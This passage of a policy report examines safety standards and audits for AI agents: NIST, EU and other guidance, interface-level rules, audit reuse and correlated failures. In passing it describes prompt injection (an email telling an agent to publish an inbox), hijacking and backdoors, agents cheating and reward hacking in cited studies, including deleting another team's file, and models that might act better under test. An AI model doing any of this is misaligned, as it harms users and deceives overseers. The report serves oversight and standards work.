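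Supporters of early standards argue that waiting for proven methods may expose the public to harm that an earlier standard could have prevented, a risk Mueller and Yoo acknowledge. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) urged AI researchers to take part in standards work "sooner rather than later", before international competition made agreement harder. The paper appeared more than five years before MCP, and many of the systems it addressed did not yet exist, but one of its distinctions applies well to agents.

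Cihon distinguishes network standards from enforced standards. Companies adopt network standards willingly because a product that connects to others is worth more. Enforced standards limit harm to other people, so a company may gain by ignoring them unless a government, customer or insurer requires compliance. The market will therefore usually produce network standards first. Agents fit this pattern so far. The largest AI companies supported MCP within about a year, but MCP only recommends, and does not require, that a person be able to refuse a tool call.

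This order of events is the best argument for acting early. If nobody adds safety features while an interface is new, thousands of services may come to depend on a version without them. The argument is weaker for the inside of a scaffold, where competitors can still copy a better safeguard within months. Roberts and Ziosi thought AI companies had little need for technical standards that connect their products. That described chatbots fairly, but it fits agents less well because they need to use other companies' tools.

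### Attaching rules to interfaces

A safety rule can cover agents with very different internal designs if it applies where they all connect to something else. French boiler law moved in this direction in 1865, when it dropped the thickness formula but still required a second safety valve and a water-level indicator. Both devices sit where the boiler meets its surroundings or its operator, so manufacturers could redesign the interior without making the rule obsolete.

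A good place to apply a safety standard to agents is between an agent's request and the action. A standard could require any service that stores data to refuse an agent's deletion request unless the request includes a record of approval. The record would name the item, the person who approved the deletion and the time the approval expires. The service could check the record the same way whether the agent runs a simple loop or searches a tree of possible actions.

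MCP has part of what this would need, because a server can respond to a deletion request by sending the user a question. But the server can't verify that the reply came from a person and not from the agent's own software. A stronger version might have the user's phone sign the approval with a digital key that the agent can't reach, so the agent couldn't forge it.

The wording would have to avoid interface details that are likely to change. A rule written in 2025 that tied each approval to an MCP session number would have stopped working when the July 2026 version removed sessions, while a rule tied to the tool's name and inputs would have kept working.

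A rule that covered only MCP would leave the agent's other routes to the data unchecked. The service that stores the data is a better place for the check because every route ends there. The service would have to distinguish agents from their users, so agents would need separate credentials. Databases and file systems are also much older than agents, and their basic designs are more settled, so even a design standard could work at that level. It might require storage services to keep deleted files for 30 days, except where privacy law requires immediate erasure, and it would not depend on how agents work.

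Interface rules can control only what crosses the interface. A service can refuse a deletion that nobody approved, but it cannot detect whether the agent gave the user a misleading reason to approve one, or whether compaction removed an earlier instruction to leave the file alone. Preventing those failures requires tests of the whole agent or duties on its developer, and both must be updated as the scaffold's internals change.

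## What safety standards for agents are being written, and which layers do they cover?

Most safety guidance for agents is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. It is most detailed on identity and authorisation, where engineers can adapt standards that predate agents. Most bodies writing guidance also recommend isolation, logging or human approval, but they rarely say how well these have to work. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it regulates AI systems mainly by their use and has no separate category for agents.

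### The American initiative

In February 2026 NIST, the non-regulatory US standards agency, launched a programme for agents. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the programme's three parts: helping industry develop standards and lead in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and funding or conducting research on agent security and identity. NIST wanted both to make agents safer and to encourage companies to adopt them, because it thought unreliable or incompatible agents would deter customers.

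A month earlier, the agency had asked the public how to measure and improve agent security. NIST (2026) cited dangers such as hijacking, in which an attacker's instructions take over the agent, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger. The request also covered human supervision, testing, logging and incident response, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

The work on identity has gone furthest. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. The problem is easiest to see in an example. Suppose Alice asks an agent to move a meeting and gives it her password. The calendar service sees only Alice, and the agent can do anything that she can. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026,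 describes this kind of sharing as common and warns that it leaves nobody clearly accountable. A safer arrangement, using standards named in the post, could work as follows:

1. The company gives the agent its own identity and links it to Alice's.
2. The agent asks for permission to change one meeting. An extension of OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests lets it specify the action, where an older request might have covered the whole calendar.
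3. The authorisation server issues a token that expires within minutes and works only with the calendar service.
4. The agent uses a secret key to prove that the token belongs to it. A thief who copied the token from a log file could not use it without the key.
5. The calendar service records that the agent made the change on Alice's behalf.

Most of these techniques exist today, so companies can use them without waiting for a new standard. They are harder to apply to consumers' agents, because a shop doesn't control a visitor's agent and may not be able to tell it from a person, especially if the visitor has shared a password with it. Booth and colleagues limited the first project to agents that a company runs itself, which excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

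Progress has been slow compared with the pace of the technology. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, but in November 2026 NIST was still planning the demonstration. It had published a second post on the subject in October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The project will eventually produce a practice guide with worked examples. A company could follow it, but an inspector could not use it alone to pass or fail an agent.

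NIST is less sure what to recommend on human approval. In its August post, it warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. An agent that asked 300 times a day would take up 50 minutes of its user's time at ten seconds a request, so careless approval is predictable. NIST suggests that users could instead approve a plan in advance, but concedes that standards for this problem "may not exist". It also points out that an agent can ask for a password when it requests help, which would undo the benefit of a separate identity. A standard that only required approval could therefore be easy to meet and do little good.

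### Incidents, attacks and federal controls

Agents have also caused incidents while companies were still training or testing them. In October 2026, three US agencies responded with ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The agencies were NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. These documents use "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "AI", but they cover the same kind of agent, a model that scaffolding software equips with tools.

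The practices are more concrete than most agent guidance. Developers should give an agent access only to what its task requires, limit its network connections, preferably to a list of approved addresses, and route any traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also be able to stop an agent quickly, and their defences should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. Other practices cover preserving evidence, checking containment before work resumes, and notifying the government. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks, rather than companies that buy a coding assistant.

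NIST, NSA and CISA also define a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises its operator's rules or controls. This definition is a useful step towards a standard for behaviour. An agent that deletes a database against its operator's rules without being told to can count as a control incident, but if a malicious web page told it to, the agencies consider the deletion instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The damage could be identical, so an investigator would need a record of everything the model had read to tell the two cases apart.

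In November, NIST published a draft list of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. NIST (2026) says the draft concentrates on agents. The deadline for comments is 18 December (Hamin, 2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). The draft supplies definitions that later standards could use but sets no requirements.

A less prominent NIST project could have more force. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must apply to their information systems. The consultancy IDMWORKS reports that NIST is adapting the catalogue to five uses of AI, including single agents and teams of agents. If federal agencies adopt these versions, suppliers may have to meet them to win government work. Pillsbury expects a similar effect in finance and other regulated industries, where supervisors and buyers often rely on NIST's voluntary guidance.

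### European and international standards

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits. An agent that does this work is subject to the same rules as any other AI system. The system must record events automatically, people must be able to oversee and stop it, and it must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. These requirements apply whatever the system's architecture, and developers must decide for themselves how to meet them, for example which of an agent's thousands of events to record.

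European standards are supposed to supply that detail. The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them on ten subjects, including logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the law. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show for itself that it meets the law.

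| Date | Step in the original timetable or its revision |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline for the standards |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| October 2025 | A draft standard on quality management opens for public comment |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes delaying the high-risk duties |
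| August 2026 | Original start date for most high-risk duties |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | Latest start dates in the Commission's proposal, the second for AI inside products such as medical devices |

The Commission gave the late standards as a main reason for the delay. So even a law that assumes no particular architecture can depend on technical detail that takes years to agree. The Act's rules for general-purpose models come closer to covering how agents behave. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk must test them, including by simulating attacks, and reduce the risks they find. A different company that builds a scaffold around such a model and switches off the approval step may have no equivalent duty unless the agent has a high-risk use.

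The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a process standard that requires an organisation to set a policy for AI, assess risks and keep improving its controls. Organisations adopt it voluntarily and can seek certification. It applies to companies using any kind of AI, from spam filters to agents, and so sets no specific requirements for an agent's sandbox or log. A related vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve goals. That definition would fit many robots and game-playing programs with no language model. One reader's comment under NIST's August post mentions ISO work on agent harnesses, without details. Such work would bring ISO's standards much closer to the scaffold.

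### Singapore, China and industry projects

In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agents, which its government expects to revise. It recommends that organisations limit risks before deployment by restricting an agent's tools, data and independence, and that they name the people responsible for the agent. It also recommends technical controls, testing and user training. Under the framework, people should approve significant steps, such as payments or irreversible actions. Because approval depends on an action's consequences, the framework avoids the endless requests that NIST warns about and doesn't assume a particular agent loop.

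China distinguishes more clearly between mandatory national standards, which have the prefix "GB", and recommended ones, which have the prefix "GB/T". The AI standards China completed in 2025 include a mandatory one on labelling generated content and a recommended one on the security of generative AI services. They deal mainly with training data and what a model may write, and much less with what an agent may do on a computer.

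Chinese practice shows that a standard can set numerical requirements for model behaviour. A technical document from February 2024, which regulators have used when reviewing services, requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. An equivalent for agents would have to count actions, which are harder to judge. A reviewer can judge a refusal from the text alone, but whether an agent was wrong to delete a file depends on the user's instructions and on what else the file was for.

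The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer organisation known for its lists of common software flaws, published ten main risks for agents in December 2025:

| OWASP risk | Main layer concerned |
|---|---|
| An attacker changes the agent's goal | Model and context |
| The agent misuses its tools | Tools and permissions |
| The agent abuses an identity or its privileges | Identity and authorisation |
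| A tool or other outside component is compromised | Supply chain |
| The agent runs harmful code | Isolation |
| False information enters its memory or context | Memory and context |
| Agents exchange messages insecurely | Agent-to-agent protocol |
| One failure spreads through connected systems | Whole system |
| People trust the agent too much | Human approval |
| The agent acts outside its intended role | Model behaviour |

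This edition of the OWASP list is complete but not binding. It pairs the risks with ways to reduce them, so developers can use it as a checklist, although it has no pass mark. It covers more layers than the identity projects do, probably because listing dangers requires much less agreement than producing a tested solution. It also assumes more about agents than the AI Act does, so developers of a simple agent with no long-term memory and no contact with other agents could skip parts of it.

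Other bodies have published advice that overlaps with these documents, often recommending the same measures under different names. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) associates agents with repetitive, well-defined and low-risk work, and calls for security controls where agents support critical infrastructure. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, issued version 1.0 of its own identity guide, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), in March.

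### Coverage by layer

The table gives one of the more specific requirements or recommendations for each layer and compares it with how similar today's agents are.

| Layer | Requirement or recommendation | Does it bind anyone? | Similarity among agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Give each agent its own identity and link it to a user or organisation (NIST) | No; NIST is still planning its demonstration | Low; common methods are only emerging |
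| Authorisation | Use short-lived tokens with narrow permissions (NIST) | No, though the underlying standards are well established | Fairly high for remote tools, through MCP and OAuth |
| Logging | Record events automatically (AI Act) | Yes, for high-risk uses once the duties apply | Low; formats, storage and protection vary |
| Isolation | Restrict network access and send traffic through a monitored gateway (NIST, NSA and CISA) | No | Low; some agents have no sandbox |
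| Human approval | Let people oversee and stop the system (AI Act); seek approval for significant steps (Singapore) | The AI Act's rule does, for high-risk uses; Singapore's does not | Low; products ask at different points |
| Model behaviour | Test models that pose systemic risk and reduce the risks (AI Act) | Yes, for their providers | Varies with the model, scaffold and instructions |

The layers that safety standards cover only partly match those where agent designs have converged. The match is closest for authorisation, because many products connect to remote tools through MCP, which already uses OAuth. The reason-and-act loop is the most widely shared part of the scaffold, but it has no safety standard of its own and appears in these documents mainly as part of the definition of an agent. Agents isolate their commands in many different ways, yet the security agencies still recommend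 isolation, because engineers had decades of experience with restricting programs before agents existed. Older standards for a layer seem to predict its coverage better than similarity between agents does.

The assumptions about architecture differ in the same way. Booth and colleagues drew an example agent that repeatedly fetches tools and information for a model, and listed MCP first among the standards they were considering. Their scheme suits an agent that calls a named calendar tool, but is harder to apply to a coding agent that runs a command on its user's machine with the user's account. NIST acknowledges that specialists have not yet agreed on how companies should deploy agents. The network rules from NIST, NSA and CISA assume less about architecture, because a gateway can block a forbidden address whether the request came through MCP, a script or a web browser.

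Some important properties get little attention, such as whether a user's prohibition survives when the scaffold compacts (shortens) its history. OWASP covers false information that someone plants in an agent's memory, but an instruction can also disappear without an attacker. Neither Booth and colleagues' questions nor the technical controls from NIST, NSA and CISA include a test for this. A fairly simple test would be to forbid an action early in a long session, wait for compaction, and then give the agent a reason to take that action.

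Dai found that three scaffolds lacked records that outsiders could verify, and standards for such records are also at an early stage. Booth and colleagues asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs, so NIST has at least recognised the problem. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions asked for durable logs that separate what a person intended from what the agent did. In the earlier example, the calendar service could record that Alice's agent moved a meeting, but not whether Alice had asked the agent to move it.

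Model behaviour is the hardest layer to standardise. NIST found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones, which shows that outsiders can compare models on a safety property. NIST also holds that such tests must keep changing because attackers adapt to each defence. The division of labour Roberts and Ziosi proposed would suit this layer. The standard would set a lasting duty to test, and a separate body would replace the tests over time.

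### Who writes the rules

The companies that control agent protocols also help write safety guidance. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre leading the American initiative as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and research. The centre's duties include helping companies develop voluntary standards and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Officials presented the initiative at a summit in India in February 2026, on a panel with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. According to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the first three used the panel to explain their own protocols.

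A company can benefit from this position without weakening a rule. If official guidance shows how to secure an agent that uses MCP, choosing MCP becomes the easy way to comply, and MCP's existing choices become the starting point. MCP recommends, but does not require, that a person can always refuse a tool call, so a practice guide that accepted conformity with MCP as sufficient would not require it either. Companies can also influence which subjects come first. Identity standards help them sell agents to cautious customers, while a limit on what a model may do could reduce their sales. The early progress on identity may reflect this influence, but a simpler explanation is that OAuth and similar standards already existed.

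The usual reply is that these companies know things that nobody else does. Someone who has not run a protocol at scale may write a rule that breaks it or that attackers can easily avoid. The expertise is also spread more widely than the panel in India suggests. *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (OpenID Foundation, 2026) describes advice from the foundation, which maintains identity standards and whose members include banks, security companies and independent researchers as well as large technology firms. The foundation told NIST that today's identity systems fall short of the finer control over agents that people expect.

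These contributors have interests too. A company that sells identity software gains from a rule that every agent must have an identity, just as the owner of a protocol gains from a rule built around it. But their interests differ, so a protocol owner that wanted weak logging would face security companies asking for stronger logging. Consumers and people whom agents affect without using them have less reason to follow a technical consultation, and less money to spend on it. Pillsbury advised its clients to comment early because they might shape the standards before buyers and regulators began to rely on them. That is sensible legal advice, and it shows how a voluntary process can favour those with the resources to take part.

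Voluntary agreement can also turn into law. At the panel in India, the centre's acting director said that brake lights are red because industry agreed on it with NIST's help, not because the government ordered it. US federal safety standard 108 now requires red brake lights. If agent rules follow the same path, today's consultations will matter more than their voluntary status suggests. Booth and colleagues asked in February 2026 for ways to make logs tamper-proof and to tie each action to a person's authorisation. Both would mean more work for protocol owners and agent developers, so one way to check whom the consultations favoured will be to see whether NIST's final guide recommends these measures.

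## Can one safety audit serve many agents?

One audit of a sandbox could serve many agents if they all use it with the same settings. An audit of an agent's behaviour is much harder to reuse, because behaviour depends on how a particular model, scaffold, set of tools and prompt work together. Other industries already rely on one assessment for many products or customers, but only where they can show that what is in use matches what the assessor examined. This is hard to show for agents because they change so often.

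### How other industries reuse an assessment

In Europe and many other places, new cars need type approval before they can be sold. The manufacturer submits sample vehicles, a laboratory tests them, and a government authority approves the type. Cars of that type then need no individual test. The authority also checks that the factory can keep making cars that match the samples, and it can later test cars from the production line. Under a 1958 UN agreement, participating countries accept one another's approvals for equipment such as brakes and headlamps.

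A car can match the approved type in every part and still behave differently on the road than it did in testing. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A model that detects a safety test and behaves better during it would defeat an audit in the same way.

Common Criteria is an international standard for assessing the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. The vendor lists its security claims and specifies the version and configuration they apply to. A licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a national body issues the certificate. About 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, mostly at the lower levels of scrutiny. A customer who switches on a feature that the laboratory excluded is no longer using the certified configuration.

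For smart cards, laboratories also reuse assessments of parts. One laboratory assesses the chip, and another relies on that work when it assesses the software running on the chip. The second laboratory still has to check that the software follows the chip's security instructions, and it tests the two together.

The US government has a similar programme for cloud services, called FedRAMP. An assessor checks the service against controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, and many federal agencies can use the evidence from that assessment. Each agency still decides whether the service is secure enough for its own data.

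| Scheme | What the assessor examines | How the scheme keeps the result valid | What the assessment leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle type approval | Samples of one type | Factory checks and tests of production cars | How the owner drives and maintains the car |
| Common Criteria | One version in one configuration | A review of each change, with a new assessment if the change is major | Features and settings outside that configuration |
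| FedRAMP | One cloud service | Regular security reports, repeat assessments and notice of significant changes | The agency's own accounts, settings and data |

### How many audits would agents need?

If an industry uses 5 models, 8 scaffolds and 50 tool servers, and each agent combines one of each, there are 2,000 possible agents. The number of audits these agents need depends on which parts can affect one another's safety.

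| Assumption | Calculation | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination may behave differently | 5 × 8 × 50 | 2,000 |
| Any two parts may interact, but three together add no new danger | (5 × 8) + (5 × 50) + (8 × 50) | 690 |
| Only the model and the scaffold interact | (5 × 8) + 50 | 90 |
| Each part is safe or unsafe by itself | 5 + 8 + 50 | 63 |

The last row shows the minimum number of audits, which is enough only if safety composes perfectly, meaning that safe parts always make a safe agent. Allowing the model and scaffold to interact adds only 27 audits to that minimum. Allowing interactions with tools adds many more because there are so many tools. The number of possible agents grows further when each agent connects to several servers at once. With two servers per agent, the 50 servers form 1,225 pairs, and the number of possible agents rises to 49,000.

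These totals also hold only if nothing changes. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that five open-source scaffolds averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, while two established programming tools, VS Code and GitHub CLI, averaged 0.6 to 0.8. If the eight scaffolds in the example each had 1.5 releases a week, and every release needed an audit with all five models, auditors would have to examine 60 pairings a week, or about 3,100 a year. At the fastest rate in the study, a new release would come out about every nine hours.

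### Why safe parts can make an unsafe agent

Two servers can each pass a safety audit and still be unsafe when one agent connects to both. For example, one server might let an agent read a user's email while another lets it post to a website. Both work exactly as described, so an auditor who examined them separately would have no reason to fail either one. But if an attacker sends the user an email with a hidden instruction to publish the inbox, an agent connected to both servers can follow it.

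Agents also do not always use the part the auditor examined. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) gave agents a set of MCP tools for a task they could also do from the command line. The agents used the MCP tools alone in only 6 of 21 runs. Changing the prompt did not fix this, but removing the command-line route did. An audit of the MCP server would have missed whatever the agents did outside it in the other 15 runs.

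Adding tools can also change what a model does. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) cites research in which models took unsafe actions more often when they could execute tools than when they could only write text, even with identical prompts and policies. A safety test of a chatbot may therefore underestimate the risk from an agent built on the same model.

Contact with other agents can have a similar effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated when the teammate's work had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An audit of one agent working alone would have missed most of this behaviour.

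### How much does the pairing matter?

The clearest measurements of scaffold effects are of task performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks, running each pairing twice. The minimal scaffold did not retry failed tool calls or check the model's work. The improved one shortened the context and retried failures. The full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state.

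| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model ranked first in a different scaffold. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by at most 5 points. On average, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

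That ratio would probably be smaller in a wider comparison, because the study used models of similar ability and deliberately different scaffolds. Some of the changes in ranking may also be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals between pairs of models, but three depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one extra success in 200 attempts. Still, public results they collected include much larger gaps. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of one set of tasks in a scaffold made for programming and 34% in a general one.

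Safety scores follow a different pattern. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) ran 60,112 tests of six models on bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. Two of these, a reason-and-act loop and a team of agents, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating scores as equivalent. The third, map-reduce, splits a question among several calls to the model and merges the answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points.

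The averages hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An auditor who tested the scaffold only with Llama 4 would have approved it as an improvement, but a customer who then used it with Opus 4.6 would have had a more sycophantic agent.

Part of the map-reduce effect arose because the scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it divided a question, so the model had to answer an open question. Gringras found that this change of format, together with the different scoring it required, could move scores by 5 to 20 points even without a scaffold. The map-reduce result is therefore weak evidence that the scaffold makes models less safe, but it shows that a score can stop applying when the scaffold changes what the model reads.

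Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. Some results might still carry over between popular coding agents, because most of them share the reason-and-act loop, which had a small effect on average. But the benchmarks tested what models said, not what they did with files or passwords, and permissions and tools matter most for those actions.

Scaffolds fitted to one model may be especially hard to reuse with another. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that a scaffold tuned for one model often does worse with another and needs adjusting when the model changes. If developers adjust it, both the model and the scaffold will differ from those audited.

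### What a model ranking leaves out

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives cheating rates for 20 models, each averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example of cheating in which an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a file another team was still using.

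The ranking lists models without naming the scaffold that ran them. If Gray Swan used the same scaffold for all 20, the ranking is a fair comparison of the models in that scaffold. If each model ran in its own developer's product, the ranking compares products, and the scaffold could explain part of the difference. Either way, a company using one of these models in another scaffold would need a new test. The smaller differences are also uncertain, since Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% had a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

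*EvilGenie* (2025) tests many models in one common scaffold and separately measures cheating in three commercial coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code. The common scaffold helps researchers compare models, while the commercial agents are closer to what a customer would buy.

Changing an agent's prompt can matter as much as changing its scaffold. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity exercises and checked whether they cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more with an anti-cheating prompt than without one. A company that copied an audited agent's prompt to a different model could therefore make that model less safe.

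Defining one term in a test prompt can sometimes change an agent's behaviour. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model used a chess program in all 20 runs of a test of "your ability to play chess". When Hoang defined the model's own ability as what it could work out for itself, the model used the program in none of five runs, though this is a small sample. Hoang argues that the original wording was ambiguous, so an auditor who called the first behaviour cheating may have been measuring the effect of the prompt more than the model's own tendencies.

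### What an auditor could reuse

The best candidates for reuse are parts with a narrow job that an auditor can test whatever the model does.

| Part | What one audit could establish | What each agent would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Commands cannot reach files or network addresses outside the limits | A check of the chosen limits and of any tools that run outside the sandbox |
| Permission code | A rule blocks every way of writing a forbidden request, such as both "/secrets" and "//secrets" | A check of the company's own rules and of routes that avoid the code |
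| Protocol conformance | The software sends valid messages and rejects credentials issued for other services | A test of what the tools do |
| Log format | Each record has fields for the time, tool, inputs and result | A check that the scaffold records every action and that nobody can alter the log |

Codex and Claude Code both use the isolation tools bubblewrap and Seatbelt, so one audit of those tools could serve both products, although it would not cover how each product configures them. The auditor of the whole agent could then rely on that earlier audit and test the parts together, as the second smart-card laboratory does.

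A safety audit of one agent can be reused for another with the same design only if they also share the same code or, for an interface, the same rules and tests.

Even a single agent may not keep its original safeguards. Barbaste and colleagues describe a program that runs agents from eleven suppliers through one interface and replaces their sandboxes and policies with its own. An audit of an agent's original sandbox would not cover the agent when this program runs it.

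Auditors can reuse little of their earlier work on model behaviour, prompts, or the customer's data and permissions. Suppose two companies install identical agents, but one agent can read a public calendar and the other can pay invoices. The same mistake might cause a missed meeting at the first company and an expensive fraud at the second. An auditor can't judge that difference from the software alone. FedRAMP similarly leaves each agency to decide what data to put in a cloud service.

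Developers could make more of an agent auditable by limiting how its parts can affect one another. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) recommends keeping inputs from users, tools, other agents and outside content distinguishable, and restricting access to each capability. In the email example, the scaffold could require the user's approval before posting anything that came from the inbox. An auditor could test that rule once, with many pairs of servers, because it would not depend on the model noticing the attack. If such limits worked reliably, the number of audits would fall from 2,000 towards 90.

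### Certificates and disclosure

Existing certificates cover different things, and a buyer can easily mistake one for another. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, while MCP's conformance tests cover messages. AIUC-1, a certificate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is closer to an agent audit because it combines a review of a company's safeguards with technical tests at least every quarter. In a quarter, though, a scaffold would go through about 20 releases at the slowest rate Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured and 234 at the fastest.

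Relying on someone else's audit also means trusting the auditor. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations, called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these conditions do not cover evaluators' recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting or pending job offers. Evaluators may also soften their findings to keep access to future models, which a rule about present finances does not address. According to Faisal, Gray Swan funds its own public tests but sells private evaluations to AI developers. Such ties do not show that a result is wrong, but a biased audit would do more damage if many buyers relied on it.

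Buyers often have no audit to reuse. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some developers may have run tests privately, which would help their own engineers, but a customer or regulator could not tell what the tests covered.

Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" to accompany each benchmark result. It would list details such as the scaffold's tools, context limits, retry rules, logs, permission settings and points of human approval. They designed it for comparing performance, but it would also let a buyer see how an audited agent differs from the one on sale. NIST similarly suggests that evaluators who cannot share full records of their tests could still share the configurations they used.

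A card describes what the auditor tested, but it cannot prove that a customer is running the same system. For an open-source scaffold, the customer can compare a hash of the installed code with one in the audit report. A hosted model is harder to check because its supplier can change it without sending the customer new software. Scaffolds also rarely keep records that outsiders can verify, so an investigator may be unable to confirm afterwards which version was running.

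### What should trigger a new audit?

Car regulators already deal with products that change after approval. A UN regulation adopted in 2020 requires manufacturers to track the software in approved vehicle systems and assess each update before releasing it. If an update affects what the authority approved, the manufacturer needs an extension or a new approval, but other updates can go ahead without one.

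A similar rule for agents would have to separate changes that can alter safety from those that almost certainly can't. The study of scaffold releases offers some help. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model, on 50 tasks each. The success rate did not improve significantly, even though later versions used nearly twice as many tokens. Changes to context management and to the code that connects to the model were most likely to accompany worse results. Every specific decline they documented occurred in an update that had passed the project's automated checks, so a developer's assurance that an update passed its tests would not be enough to keep an audit valid.

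Changes to security components had safe or neutral effects in the same study, but only on fixing bugs and on cost. A release could remove a permission check without affecting either, so an auditor should not treat those changes as low risk. A workable set of triggers might look like this:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Wording or colours in the user interface | Keep the existing audit |
| Sandbox or permission code | Repeat the audit of that part and test every route around it |
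| Context management or the connection to the model | Repeat the behavioural tests, including whether prohibitions survive compaction |
| A new model, or a new version of the same model | Audit the new pairing with the scaffold |
| A tool that can spend money, delete data or send information out | Test the tool together with those the agent already has |
| A new system prompt or wider permissions | Repeat the tests for the affected tasks |
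| A serious incident | Suspend reliance on the audit until someone finds the cause |

Auditors could run smaller tests between full audits. A 300-task trial after each release would catch most agents that make an unapproved deletion once in 100 tasks, and repeating the 3,000-task trial at intervals could catch rarer failures. Automatic updates make even the short trial difficult, because the new version may reach users before anyone has tested it.

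A company can avoid that problem by staying on the audited version, but it then misses security fixes. Users of Common Criteria products have long faced the same choice, since the certificate may not cover a patched product. A standard for agents could let companies install urgent fixes at once if they test the new version within a few days and can roll back. The exception would need to be narrow, because developers could otherwise describe every release as urgent.

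## Do agents built alike fail together?

Agents that share a model, a component or a design idea can fail together far more often than by chance, and so can agents that share no code. When researchers had five brands of coding agent write the same program, many of the programs failed on exactly the same inputs. However, sharing one well-tested component can be safer than using several poor ones.

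### Measuring correlation

Suppose two agents each fail on a task with probability *p*. Their correlation, *ρ*, is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the agents always fail together. The probability that both fail is:

*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The first term is the probability that both agents fail if their failures are independent, and the second is what correlation adds. If *p* is 1% and *ρ* is 0.3, both agents fail on about 0.31% of tasks, about 31 times the 0.01% expected under independence. A company that uses the second agent to check the first would therefore miss nearly one in three of the first agent's failures, compared with one in 100 if the failures were independent.

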